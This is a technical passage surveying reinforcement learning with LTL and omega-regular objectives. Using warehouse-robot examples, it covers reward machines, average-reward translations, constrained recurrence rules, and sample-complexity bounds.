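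4. Lower p slightly below 1. If the change is small enough, the left road still earns more, but it reaches the dock with probability p, while the right road reaches it with probability 1.

For example, take a reward of 1 on arrival, with p = 0.9. With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.001, the right road is worth about 0.09 from the gate. Raising γ to 0.99999 lifts this to 0.99, but lowering q to 0.000001 brings it back to 0.09.

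The proof never uses the form of the reward, so it also covers rewards that depend on the whole history. It does not contradict the guarantees for the goal sink and the two discount factors, because those let the parameter depend on the environment. Alur and colleagues also consider constructions that change the environment, as the goal sink does. They prove that no such construction with a fixed discounted reward can ensure, in every environment, that policies close enough to the best reward are also close to the best satisfaction probability. (This result assumes that each simulated step uses at most one real step.)

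### Why the average needs a memory

Average reward handles the fork correctly because a reward of 1 at every step after success makes the average equal the satisfaction probability, however rarely the gate opens. A safety rule works the same way, with a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation.

Recurrence is harder to express as an average reward. Alur and colleagues prove that no finite reward machine that reads only labels can do this for G F charger in every MDP. Such a machine must give a higher average reward to a robot that is always on its charger than to one that never charges. But a robot that charges once every million steps produces almost the same labels as one that never charges, so it receives almost the same average reward. A policy that stays on the charger forever with probability slightly below 1, and otherwise never charges, therefore earns more than the policy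 that charges once every million steps, even though only the latter satisfies the rule with certainty.

Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine that also reads states and actions could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can. The paper first shows that a plain reward on states and actions is not enough, using the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. Every successful run ends with the car driving round the same loop forever, and so does a run that never visits the station. These runs all have the same average reward, so no plain reward can distinguish them, even if the designer knows all the probabilities.

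A reward that also depends on the automaton's state would solve the petrol problem, but not every problem. For example, each road from the fork could end at a charger. The robot can stay at the left charger forever, but it must wait at a gate before each visit to the right one. If the gate never opens, waiting violates G F charger, so it must have a lower average reward than staying at the left charger. If the gate opens once in a million steps, waiting satisfies the rule with probability 1, but its average reward is almost the same as if the gate never opened. The machine can reward both cases correctly only if its state records whether the gate has ever opened.

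### A machine that records transitions

Le and colleagues' reward machine keeps a set E of the product transitions the robot has seen. At each step it computes the accepting end components that would exist if the product had no other transitions, and rewards the robot for following one of them.

Rewarding the robot only for being inside an accepting component is not enough, because it can stay inside one by shuttling between the aisle and the dock without ever charging. Le and colleagues therefore use *simple* components, which allow exactly one action in each state. A robot that keeps taking these actions visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1, so it satisfies the rule. Every accepting end component contains a simple accepting one, which can be found by deleting surplus actions while keeping a path to an accepting state.

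The machine also has a flag, which is initially raised. The robot receives a reward of 1 whenever the flag is raised and its current state belongs to a listed component. If the robot takes a known transition using an action that the component does not allow, the flag is lowered and the rewards stop. Only a transition the robot has never seen before can raise the flag again.

Suppose a product has two states, the charger, which is accepting, and the aisle. At the charger, the robot can only drive to the aisle. In the aisle, it can wait or return to the charger.

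| Step | State | Action | New transition? | Reward | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | charger | drive | yes | 0 | no component known |
| 2 | aisle | wait | yes | 0 | one component known, but not accepting |
| 3 | aisle | return | yes | 0 | accepting component known: drive, return |
| 4 | charger | drive | no | 1 | flag stays up |
| 5 | aisle | wait | no | 1 | flag goes down |
| 6 | aisle | return | no | 0 | flag stays down |

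If the robot had returned at step 5 and kept alternating, it would have earned 1 at every later step and averaged 1. After its mistake, no unseen transitions remain, so it earns 0 forever, even if it then returns to the charger every second step.

This is harsh, but it does not spoil the ranking at the top. Write J(π) for the average reward of a policy π. Le and colleagues prove two facts: J(π) is never more than the probability that π satisfies the rule, and for every π there is some policy π′ whose average reward is at least that probability. If π̂ maximises J, then for every π

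Pr(π satisfies) ≤ J(π′) ≤ J(π̂) ≤ Pr(π̂ satisfies).

The same chain shows that a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

The first fact holds because a run with average reward 1 must eventually follow one listed component forever. It takes each of that component's actions infinitely often, so with probability 1 all their possible outcomes occur, and the component is real. The charger at the top of the stairs could score 0.91 under the goal sink, but Le and colleagues' machine rewards the robot only until it slips, then adds the slip to E and stops the reward, so the average is 0 for every positive slip probability.

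For the second fact, π′ copies π until the run reaches a real simple accepting component, and then takes the actions the component allows. Runs that satisfy the rule reach such a component with probability 1.

One drawback is that the machine can be large. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton. Otherwise, it has to store E. The seven-state warehouse product has 17 possible transitions, so E could take up to 2¹⁷ = 131,072 values.

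The other drawback is the time that learning takes. To find a policy with the best average reward, Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round k they use γ = 1 − 1/k, an error of at most 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy is optimal. The learner cannot detect when it has reached that round, and no algorithm can give a general bound on the number of samples. Training therefore still uses discounting, but nobody has to guess a single γ close enough to 1.

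### Learning in a single lifetime

The table also shows why Le and colleagues' machine is a poor fit for a robot that must learn from one uninterrupted run, since a single mistake can leave the robot without reward forever. *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) makes learning from such a run possible by requiring the rule to be an absolute liveness property and the MDP to be communicating.

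The best policy then satisfies the rule with probability 0 or 1 (see the section on visible violations), so a preference for frequent visits is harmless. In the two-action example, B's sink would need a way out, so B could also lead to certain success. A reward of 1 per accepting transition is therefore almost enough.

The remaining problem is that the product may not be communicating even when the environment is. In the automaton for F G charger, for example, a robot that jumps and then leaves the charger is stuck in a rejecting state. Earlier methods restart the environment after each episode, which also restarts the automaton. Kazemi and colleagues instead add an action that resets only the automaton, wherever the robot is, and incurs a penalty c. A run with finitely many resets satisfies an absolute liveness rule if the part after the last reset does.

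The penalty c, a negative reward for each reset, has to be large enough to stop the robot from resetting forever. For example, a robot might repeatedly take nine accepting transitions, each with reward 1, then spoil the run and reset. With c = −1 it averages (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 earned by a policy that satisfies the rule but takes an accepting transition only every second step. With c = −10 it averages −0.1, which is less. Any c below −1/p_min works, where p_min is a lower bound on the number of resets per step among policies that reset forever. This bound depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so average reward, like discounting, needs a parameter that the learner cannot calculate.

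The guarantee covers deterministic policies that depend only on the current product state. With unlimited memory, a robot could sit on the charger for one step, leave and reset, then do the same with two steps, three steps and so on. Its average reward tends to 1, although it never stays on the charger for good.

For learning, Kazemi and colleagues use Differential Q-learning, which subtracts a running estimate r̄ of the average reward instead of discounting:

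Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r − r̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The algorithm converges in communicating MDPs if, among other conditions, the robot keeps trying every action in every state.

In the 2026 journal version, Kazemi and colleagues compare this method with two discounted methods, the goal sink and the two discount factors, on ten benchmarks. They first trained each method without restarting the environment, using 200 randomly drawn settings per benchmark for 10 million steps. On many benchmarks, no setting of either discounted method succeeded. On every benchmark, at least one setting of the average-reward method produced a policy with satisfaction probability 1.

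They then allowed the discounted methods to restart and tuned all three by hand. These are the training times in seconds for half of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Product states | Average reward, no restarts | Goal sink, restarts | Two discounts, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
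| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Across all ten benchmarks, average reward was the fastest on three and tied on one. At least one discounted method beat it on the other six, including the two largest. So the evidence favours average reward when restarts are impossible, but not otherwise. It also does not show how much of the advantage comes from the average itself, because Kazemi and colleagues did not give the discounted methods the reset action. The penalty also needed some care, since they used −1 on most benchmarks but −150 on "adverse".

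### Adding a reward for work

In the journal version, the robot can also earn an ordinary average reward while satisfying the rule with the highest possible probability. Suppose it earns 1 for each step it stays at a workbench, but must keep returning to its charger. If it works for k steps between visits and each round trip takes two steps, its average reward is k/(k + 2). This average rises with k but stays below 1 for any fixed k.

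Kazemi and colleagues' reward machine requires the robot to show from time to time that it can still charge. In normal mode the robot receives its ordinary reward. At each step, with a small probability β, the machine switches to a second mode, which lowers every reward below the lowest reward in normal mode. The next accepting transition ends this mode. The robot can also leave it, or reset its automaton, by taking a large penalty.

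For every ε, some choice of β and the penalties makes the best policy in this product satisfy the rule with the highest possible probability and come within ε of the best average reward. After training, the robot can shrink β over time, so that it visits the charger less and less often and its average reward rises to the optimum. As with the reset penalty, the right values depend on the environment.

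In seven small case studies, the learned policies all satisfied their rules with probability 1. Their average reward was 0.999 in the one case where the optimum was 1, and between −0.100 and 0.004 in the six where it was 0. (The values above 0 are presumably estimation error.)

This approach ranks the rule strictly above the reward, so it cannot express a threshold such as "charge forever with probability at least 0.8". Such thresholds matter when failures are permanent or when two rules conflict.

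### Two rules at once

In constrained problems of that kind, the robot must maximise the probability of satisfying one rule, the objective, while satisfying another, the constraint, with probability at least p. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, the first version of their paper on constrained recurrence, show that an obvious approach fails: building Le and colleagues' machine for each rule, then maximising the first average reward while keeping the second at p or above.

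The cause is that, as described above, a run can satisfy a rule and still earn nothing. This is harmless with a single rule, because some optimal policy always earns the full reward. But with two rules, the policies that earn the full reward from one machine may be wrong for the other.

Their counterexample has two places, which could be a dock and a charger. The robot starts at the dock, and at each place it can stay or drive to the other. The objective is G F dock and the constraint is G F charger, with p = 1. Driving back and forth forever satisfies both. But the machine for the dock lists the component "stay at the dock", and the machine for the charger lists "stay at the charger".

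| Policy | Reward from dock machine | Reward from charger machine | Satisfies G F dock | Satisfies G F charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay at the dock | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| drive to the charger and stay | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| drive back and forth | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |

The translated constraint requires an average of 1 from the charger machine, so the robot must end up parked on the charger, where it satisfies the objective with probability 0 instead of 1. Both machines could have listed the component "drive, drive", which would have solved this example, but they are constructed separately, and nothing ensures that they list the same component.

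Wagner and colleagues repair the translation by giving both machines the same record of seen transitions and the same list of components. For each product state, the list needs one component that is accepting for both rules or, if none exists, at most one for each rule. The robot also gets an extra action for each position in the list, which it uses to declare the component it will stay in. These actions do not move the robot.

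Once it has committed, the robot must take a shortest path inside the component to an accepting state. If the component is accepting for both rules, its target alternates between accepting states for one rule and for the other. While the robot keeps to its commitment, each machine gives a reward of 1 per step, provided the component is accepting for that machine's rule. If the robot strays from the path, both machines stop giving rewards until the robot sees a new transition, after which it can commit again.

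In the example, the robot commits to the component that contains both places and drives back and forth between them. Both machines now give it a reward of 1 per step, so it meets the constraint and achieves the objective with probability 1. A robot that commits to this component and then parks gets no reward from either machine.

The extra actions also help when the objective and the constraint conflict. Let the objective be F G dock and the constraint F G charger, with p = 0.8. No run can satisfy both. The robot can commit to the dock with probability 0.2, and otherwise drive to the charger and commit there. Its average reward is then 0.2 for the objective and 0.8 for the constraint. The machines record the commitment, so the robot makes its random choice only once, as optimal constrained policies sometimes must.

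Wagner and colleagues state that removing the extra actions from any optimal policy for the repaired problem gives an optimal policy for the original one. Their extended abstract does not include a proof of this theorem or use the translation for learning. Their algorithm instead estimates the transition probabilities and solves a linear program, and it too reaches the optimum only in the limit.

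## Does a best policy exist under a liveness constraint?

Among the policies that satisfy a liveness rule, there may be none that earns the highest discounted reward. A best policy does exist if the objective and the constraint are both recurrence rules, as at the end of the previous section, and some policy meets the constraint.

### Putting off the report

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it files its report and nothing afterwards, and it must satisfy F report with probability 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that waits k steps before reporting earns

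1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ = 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ).

This is 6.5 for 10 steps, 9.95 for 50 steps and 9.9997 for 100 steps. The supremum, the smallest number that no permitted policy exceeds, is 10. Only a robot that never reports earns 10, and never reporting breaks the rule.

Allowing the policy to use randomness or memory doesn't make a best policy exist. If a policy reports with probability 1 and has expected reward V, a robot that waits one step before following it also reports with probability 1 and has expected reward 1 + 0.9V. This is more than V because V is below 10, so every permitted policy has a better one. Lowering the required probability to 0.8 doesn't produce a best policy either. The robot can then skip the report in a fifth of its runs, but it still gains by waiting longer in the others.

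Zeitler and colleagues prove with a three-state example that a best policy may not exist. In the first state, the agent chooses between a detour, which earns 1 and brings it back, and a move to a goal that it can never leave. It must reach the goal with probability 1. Every extra detour increases the reward, so no number of detours is best. A deterministic stationary policy makes the same choice each time, so it earns 0 if it reaches the goal.

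A year earlier, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) noted in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* that a best strategy may not exist, even with infinite memory, when the agent must maximise the probability of satisfying a Büchi condition first and its discounted reward second. Without that priority, the patrol robot in their example would take a shorter route with a 1/5 chance of destruction, the same fault as in the two-action example.

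Safety rules do not cause this problem. Zeitler and colleagues cite a theorem by Miller and colleagues that if some policy satisfies a safety rule with probability 1, then a deterministic stationary policy earns the highest discounted reward among all policies that do. The designer can remove every action that risks a violation, now or later, and solve what remains as an ordinary reward problem.

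The difference comes from the series of robots that report later and later. Each one satisfies F report, but they behave more and more like a robot that never reports, and their discounted rewards approach that robot's reward because late steps count for so little. Under a safety rule, permitted robots can't approach a forbidden one in this way.

A designer can change the problem so that a best policy exists, either by adding a deadline or by attaching a large enough reward to the report. With a deadline of 50 steps, the rule becomes a safety rule, and the best policy is to report at the last permitted moment. If reporting earns a reward of b, waiting one more step before reporting is worth 1 + 0.9b, so the best policy is to report immediately when b is above 10. In general, a best policy exists whenever some reward-maximising policy satisfies the rule.

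### Reward first, then duty

Although the best policy may not exist, Zeitler and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 some policy satisfies the rule with probability 1 and earns within ε of the supremum. The proof covers the condition "visit a set of states infinitely often", and the product construction extends it to every omega-regular rule. It builds the policy as follows:

1. Keep only the states from which some policy satisfies the rule with probability 1, and delete every action that could lead outside them. A policy that satisfies the rule with probability 1 never leaves these states, so this step excludes no permitted policy.
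2. In what remains, find a deterministic stationary policy that maximises the discounted reward and ignores the rule. Its reward R is at least that of any permitted policy.
3. Find a second deterministic stationary policy that satisfies the rule with probability 1 from every remaining state.
4. Follow the first policy for k steps and the second one forever after.

The combined policy satisfies the rule with probability 1, because the second policy can satisfy it from any state where it takes over, regardless of what happened before. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, switching after k steps loses at most γᵏ r_max/(1 − γ) in discounted reward, so any k that brings this below ε is large enough. The printed proof has the inequality for k reversed. With γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1, k = 44 suffices for ε = 0.1 and k = 66 for ε = 0.01. Standard algorithms find both policies in polynomial time, and the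 only memory the robot needs is a counter up to k.

The proof also shows that the supremum is R. The liveness part of the rule therefore doesn't lower the supremum, except by requiring the robot to avoid states from which it might be unable to satisfy the rule, which is a safety requirement. In the original warehouse, for example, the rule could be G F charger ∧ G ¬stairs, with a reward of 1 per delivery. The first step removes the shortcut. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in the aisle and shuttles to the dock by the corridor forever earns about 3.10. This robot breaks the rule because it never charges, but the supremum for robots that follow the rule is the same.

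A near-optimal policy of this kind can be useless in practice. A robot that makes about 22 deliveries in 66 steps and then parks on its charger forever satisfies the rule. It also earns within 0.01 of the supremum, because with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, all the reward after step 66 is worth less than 0.01 at the start.

Zeitler and colleagues prove that stationary policies can also come within ε, provided they can randomise. They start from the policy that switches after k steps and define a stationary policy π by

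π(a | s) = (expected discounted number of times the old policy takes a in s) / (expected discounted number of its visits to s).

By a classical theorem, π earns the same discounted reward as the old policy for every reward function. The new part of the proof shows that π also satisfies the rule. Suppose π could get stuck in an end component without accepting states. In each state, π gives positive probability to every action the old policy ever takes there, so the old policy's actions in that component would also stay inside it. The old policy reaches the same states as π, so it would sometimes get stuck there too and break the rule, but it was built to satisfy the rule.

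The formula matches the robot that waits 50 steps before reporting with one that reports with probability about 0.00052 at each step. The second robot waits about 1,930 steps on average, almost forty times as long, yet both earn 9.95. Their rewards are equal because discounting gives late steps very little weight.

A stationary policy has an advantage when the work goes on forever. *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Rabin Games with Discounted Reward* (2015) studies a related problem in which an opponent controls some of the moves, and also finds that finite memory is not always enough for the best reward. It argues for memoryless near-optimal strategies because their future reward is near-optimal from every step of the run, whereas a finite-memory strategy may guarantee this only at the start. In the warehouse, a robot could head for the charger with probability 0.01 whenever it is in the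 aisle, take the corridor otherwise, and leave the charger at once. This robot would earn about 3.06 from the aisle, slightly less than the robot that parks after 66 steps, but it would keep delivering and charging forever.

With unlimited memory, a policy can reach the best average reward exactly, as the robot in the previous section does by charging ever more rarely. With finite memory, it can only get close. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (2018) finds a similar difference for learners that do not know the MDP. With finite memory, they can be probably approximately optimal at best, while a strategy that alternates between exploration and optimisation forever can reach the best average with probability 1. Under discounting, even unlimited memory is not enough, because each visit to the charger causes a loss that later steps never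 make up.

### A threshold on one recurrence rule

Wagner and colleagues study a problem in which the agent maximises the probability of one recurrence rule while satisfying another with probability at least q. Suppose a robot sits on a charger in an old hall. It can stay or cross to a new hall, which has both a dock and a charger. The crossing succeeds with probability 0.5, and otherwise the robot breaks permanently. The objective is G F dock, and the constraint is G F charger with probability at least 0.9.

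If the robot stays forever, it satisfies the constraint with probability 1 and the objective with probability 0. If it crosses, it can satisfy both with probability 0.5. A robot that crosses with total probability x satisfies the constraint with probability 1 − 0.5x, so x can be at most 0.2, and the best probability for the objective is 0.1.

As in the first section's example, no stationary policy leaves with total probability exactly 0.2. The only stationary policy that meets the threshold here stays forever and never reaches the dock. The robot therefore has to choose at random once, at the start, crossing with probability 0.2 and staying with probability 0.8.

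A separate difficulty in the new hall is that the robot may need randomness or memory. Suppose an aisle lies between the dock and the charger, and the robot returns to the aisle after each visit. A deterministic stationary policy makes the same choice in the aisle every time, so the robot visits only one of the two. The robot can instead choose at random each time and visit both infinitely often with probability 1, or it can use one bit of memory to record which place it visited last, and alternate.

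Wagner and colleagues prove that these two additions are enough whenever some policy meets the constraint. An optimal policy can then be a mixture of two stationary policies, each of which may randomise at every step, or a mixture of two deterministic policies that use one extra bit of memory. If the constraint must hold with probability 1, the robot doesn't need the initial draw between policies.

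The mixture meets the threshold only when the probability is calculated before the draw. Once the robot has drawn "cross", it follows a policy that satisfies the constraint with probability 0.5. Across a large fleet, about 90% of robots would keep charging forever. Requiring a 0.9 chance for each robot after the draw is a stricter constraint, and in this example only "stay" meets it.

### Collapsing the end components

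In their proof, Wagner and colleagues first simplify the MDP by turning each maximal end component (an end component that no larger one contains) into a single state. From there, the robot can take any action that might lead out of the component, or a new action called "stay". Staying ends the run in one of four final states, depending on whether the component contains target states for both rules, only the objective, only the constraint, or neither.

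In the example, the old charger, the new hall and the broken robot's resting place are three components:

| Component | Result of "stay" | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Old charger | constraint only | crossing: new hall or breakdown, each with probability 0.5 |
| New hall | both rules | none |
| Breakdown | neither rule | none |

The collapse removes every loop in which the robot could put off its decision forever, so every policy now reaches a final state with probability 1. It also turns recurrence into reachability. The robot chooses between staying and crossing only once, so a stationary policy in the collapsed MDP can cross with probability exactly 0.2. With x for that probability, the whole problem is

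maximise 0.5x subject to (1 − x) + 0.5x ≥ 0.9 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

For larger MDPs, the variables are the expected numbers of times the robot takes each action in the collapsed MDP, and linear equations ensure that it enters and leaves each state equally often. The solutions form a set with flat sides and finitely many corners, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic stationary policy. The threshold adds one more inequality, which cuts the set along a flat surface, so each new corner lies on an edge between two old ones. Some optimal solution is therefore an old corner or a mixture of two, so two policies suffice.

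The robot then carries out each choice in the original MDP. If the choice is to leave a component by a particular action, the robot moves within the component until it reaches the state where that action is available. If the choice is to stay, it picks the component's actions at random forever and so visits every state in the component infinitely often. The deterministic version instead follows shortest paths to the target states, and its extra bit records which rule's target comes next.

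Much of this approach goes back to *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008). They considered any number of omega-regular rules, each with its own required probability. They reduced the problem to reachability and solved it as a linear program in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. They described the trade-off between the rules with a Pareto curve, the set of achievable combinations of probabilities in which no probability can be raised without lowering another.

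In their first example, the agent chooses among three actions. The first reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never target 2. The second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never target 1. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. If the agent must reach target 2 with probability at least 0.65, it maximizes its probability of reaching target 1 by choosing the second and third actions with equal probability, which gives 0.25. The first action does not help, because mixing it with the second to meet the same threshold reaches target 1 with probability of only about 0.11.

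Etessami and colleagues also had to deal with infinite visit counts. If a robot stays on its charger forever, its expected number of visits is infinite, and a linear program can't use that as a variable. They therefore first removed all states from which no target is reachable. Their result for reachability is that randomised stationary policies suffice when the agent can never leave a target. For recurrence rules they proved only that some finite amount of memory is enough, depending on the MDP and the rules. Wagner and colleagues reduce this to a single draw or a single draw plus one bit for the case of one objective and one constraint. (They also give a learning algorithm, whose data requirements belong to a later section.)

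### Why delay matters in only one of the problems

A best policy exists for two recurrence rules because of two properties of the linear program. Its objective is a linear function, which always reaches its maximum on a bounded set that includes its boundary, and for recurrence rules every point of that set corresponds to a policy. Waiting a thousand steps before crossing to the new hall changes neither probability, so the robot gains nothing by delaying.

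Putting off the report also leaves the probability of reporting unchanged, but each delay slightly increases the discounted reward. Policies can achieve reward and probability pairs such as (9.95, 1) and (9.9997, 1), and can get arbitrarily close to (10, 1), but no policy achieves (10, 1) itself, which is the pair the designer asked for.

Two objectives alone do not cause this. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger showed that randomised stationary policies suffice for any achievable combination of several discounted rewards, according to Etessami and colleagues. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) proves that policies can achieve every point on the Pareto curve for several average rewards, though they may need memory and randomness. Zeitler and colleagues attribute the difficulty of their problem to combining a discounted reward with an undiscounted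 probability.

### Why a discount close to 1 does not help

Discounting both recurrence rules gives a constrained MDP that has a best policy for every γ below 1. However, that policy can be badly wrong for the original problem, even as γ approaches 1.

In the two-hall example, let the robot receive a reward of 1 when it reaches the new hall and a cost of 1 when it breaks. Both are discounted, and the expected cost must be at most 0.1. If the robot crosses with probability λ at each step, its discounted cost is

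0.5 · λ/(1 − γ(1 − λ)).

Setting this equal to 0.1 gives λ = 0.2(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.2γ), which is close to (1 − γ)/4 when γ is near 1.

| γ | Chance of crossing per step | Average wait before crossing | Discounted cost | True probability of breaking the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0025 | 400 steps | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.00025 | 4,000 steps | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.000025 | 40,000 steps | 0.1 | 0.5 |

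Raising γ gives later steps more weight in the discounted cost, but the robot then waits longer before crossing, which cancels the effect. For every γ below 1, the robot eventually crosses with probability 1 and breaks the constraint with probability 0.5, five times the permitted probability. As γ approaches 1, λ approaches 0, and the limiting policy errs in the opposite direction by staying on the old charger forever. It satisfies the constraint with probability 1 but the objective with probability 0.

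The correct mixture, which crosses immediately with probability 0.2, has the same discounted reward and cost as these stationary policies, so they are equivalent in the discounted problem. A standard solver returns a stationary policy because one is always enough for discounted problems. When γ = 0.99, Zeitler and colleagues' formula for π converts the correct mixture into the stationary policy with λ ≈ 0.0025. This conversion is valid in their proof because it preserves satisfaction with probability 1, but it does not preserve satisfaction with probability 0.9.

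A solver can avoid the error by searching only among mixtures of deterministic stationary policies in the collapsed MDP. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so one γ close enough to 1 makes all their discounted values nearly correct. But many learners train a single neural network that assigns probabilities to actions from the current product state alone. Such a network can't represent "cross at once with probability 0.2, otherwise never" unless it also receives the result of the initial draw.

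## How are policies trained to earn reward under such a constraint?

An optimal policy may not exist under a liveness constraint, so a training method has to either accept a near-optimal policy or search a smaller set of policies. Methods also differ in how much knowledge of the environment they assume, from planners that are given every transition probability to neural networks that learn only from experience.

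### Planning with known transitions

Early methods assumed a known model. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* cites *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ding and colleagues, 2014) as an example. Kalagarla and colleagues maximise discounted reward over policies that satisfy the rule with probability 1. Their reason is that planners for endless tasks such as surveillance minimised a long-run average cost, which can neglect how the robot behaves before it settles into a routine.

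Their planner adds the goal sink to the product MDP and solves for two sets of numbers. The first, x(s, a), is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s before it reaches the sink. The second, y(s, a), is the discounted expected number of times it does so in the product without the sink. Linear equations make the flow out of each state equal the flow into it, plus 1 at the starting state. For y, each step also multiplies the flow by γ. Setting the flow into the sink to 1 guarantees that the robot satisfies the rule, and the planner maximises the reward Σ r(s, a) y(s, a).

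The two sets must describe the same policy, so they have to divide each state's visits among its actions in the same proportions. That condition is not linear, so Kalagarla and colleagues allow only one action per state. A binary variable is 1 if the policy takes a in s and 0 otherwise, and when it is 0, x(s, a) and y(s, a) must be 0 too. A standard solver can then find the best deterministic stationary policy on the product.

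There are finitely many such policies, so a best one exists whenever any of them satisfies the rule, but its reward can be far below the supremum. For the robot that earns 1 per step until it files its report, the only two such policies are reporting at once and never reporting. Only the first satisfies the rule, and it earns 0, while a robot that counts its steps can earn almost 10.

*Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* assumes that the designer knows only which transitions are possible and a lower bound on their probabilities. The agent has to learn the probabilities and rewards while obeying the rule. In one example, the agent repeatedly chooses between actions a and b. Choosing a forever satisfies the rule with probability 1, but b may earn a higher average reward. The agent tries each action n times. If b looks better, it chooses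 b for K steps, then a once, and repeats this forever.

With n and K large enough, the agent's average reward is within any chosen ε of the best with high probability. Even if unlucky samples lead the agent to choose the worse action, it still satisfies the rule, because it plays action a infinitely often either way. If some strategy satisfies the rule on every run, rather than only with probability 1, a learner with unlimited memory can also satisfy it on every run.

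No single use of b breaks the rule, so the designer can't enforce it by deleting forbidden actions before learning starts, as they could with a safety rule. The agent has to keep returning to a even after it has learned that b earns more reward.

### Three stages with a simulator

In their 2022 paper, Voloshin and colleagues assume a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. Among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability, they look for one that minimises J + λg. J is the expected cost before the run settles into the states it will keep visiting, g is the average cost per step afterwards, and λ sets the weight on g. Both costs count only runs that satisfy the rule. Their algorithm works in three stages:

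1. Find the accepting end components. The learner samples every action in every state until it has probably seen all possible transitions. A standard graph algorithm then finds the maximal end components, and the learner keeps those that contain an accepting state.
2. Find a cheap routine inside each component. The learner estimates the transition probabilities and computes a policy with low average cost, using the most favourable probabilities that are consistent with the samples.
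3. Find a cheap route to the components. This is a shortest-path problem in which entering a component with average cost g adds a final cost of λg.

The first stage needs a known lower bound β on every nonzero transition probability. If β = 0.1, then 44 samples of an action miss a given possible outcome with probability at most 0.01. Without β, the learner could never tell whether an outcome it hasn't seen is impossible or only rare.

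The third stage must also handle runs that get trapped in a rejecting component and accumulate cost forever. Voloshin and colleagues cap the total cost at V̄/ε_φ, where V̄ is a bound on the ordinary cost of a policy and ε_φ is the acceptable loss in satisfaction probability. A policy that gives up ε_φ of that probability therefore incurs about V̄ in extra cost, which is as much as it could save. The algorithm also requires every step to have a positive cost, since otherwise a policy could follow a zero-cost loop forever and never reach an accepting component.

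### Why the routine needs a little randomness

The routine with the lowest average cost in an accepting component may never visit the accepting state. Suppose the robot works at a bench, where each step costs 1, and the trips to and from the charger cost 3 each. Staying at the bench forever has the lowest average cost, 1, but it breaks the rule G F charger.

Voloshin and colleagues fix this by having the robot follow the lowest-cost routine with probability 1 − η and pick one of the component's actions at random with probability η. The robot then visits every state in the component infinitely often with probability 1. It has two actions at the bench, so with η = 0.02 it leaves with probability 0.01 per step. It stays for 99 steps on average between trips, so the average cost is (99 + 6)/(99 + 2) ≈ 1.04. With η = 0.002, the average cost is about 1.004.

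Any smaller positive η gives a still lower cost, so this problem has no optimal stationary policy either. The paper's theorem compares the learned policy with an optimal one, and in cases like this the comparison only makes sense against the lowest cost that policies can approach.

Random detours can also be extremely slow. If the charger were three steps from the bench and the lowest-cost routine always led straight back, the robot would have to choose the unlikely action three times in a row. With η = 0.02 and two actions per state, each attempt would succeed about one time in a million. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that their policy may take exponentially long to complete one round of an endless task. They suggest adding a time limit to the formula or a cost that favours frequent visits. Scheduled detours, such as taking action a once every K steps, would also avoid the problem,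 but they need memory.

### The sample bound, term by term

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed for each state-action pair is

1/β + |S|² V̄⁴ / (ε_V² c_min² ε_φ⁴) + (λ²/ε_V²) Σᵢ |Aᵢ|² c_max² / (1 − Δᵢ)².

With high probability, the learned policy is then within ε_φ of the best satisfaction probability and within ε_V of the best cost (weighted by the satisfaction probability).

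The first term is the number of samples needed to find the components, and the second is the number needed to find a route to them. Here |S| is the number of product states and c_min is the smallest cost of a step. Halving ε_φ multiplies the second term by 16. With 100 states, V̄ = 10, c_min = ε_V = 1 and ε_φ = 0.1, that term comes to 10¹² samples per pair.

The third term covers the routines. |Aᵢ| is the number of states in component i, c_max is the largest cost of a step, and Δᵢ measures how slowly the robot's position in the component becomes independent of where it started. A component with Δᵢ = 0.99 needs 10,000 times as many samples as one with Δᵢ = 0. Δᵢ is calculated by comparing the next-step probabilities of every pair of states, so it equals 1 if any two states have no possible next state in common. Distant cells in a large grid normally have none in common, which makes the bound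 infinite.

In a Pacman game where the agent had to eventually collect food and always avoid a ghost, the algorithm found a good policy after 11 samples per pair, or about 66,000 in total. In theory, though, the first stage alone required about 350 samples per pair. The algorithm's satisfaction probability approached 1 much faster than that of Logically-Constrained RL, a Q-learning method, even after Voloshin and colleagues gave that method a heavily shaped reward. In a second task, driving an underpowered car up to a flag, the baseline also did fairly well with a shaped reward but learned nothing without one.

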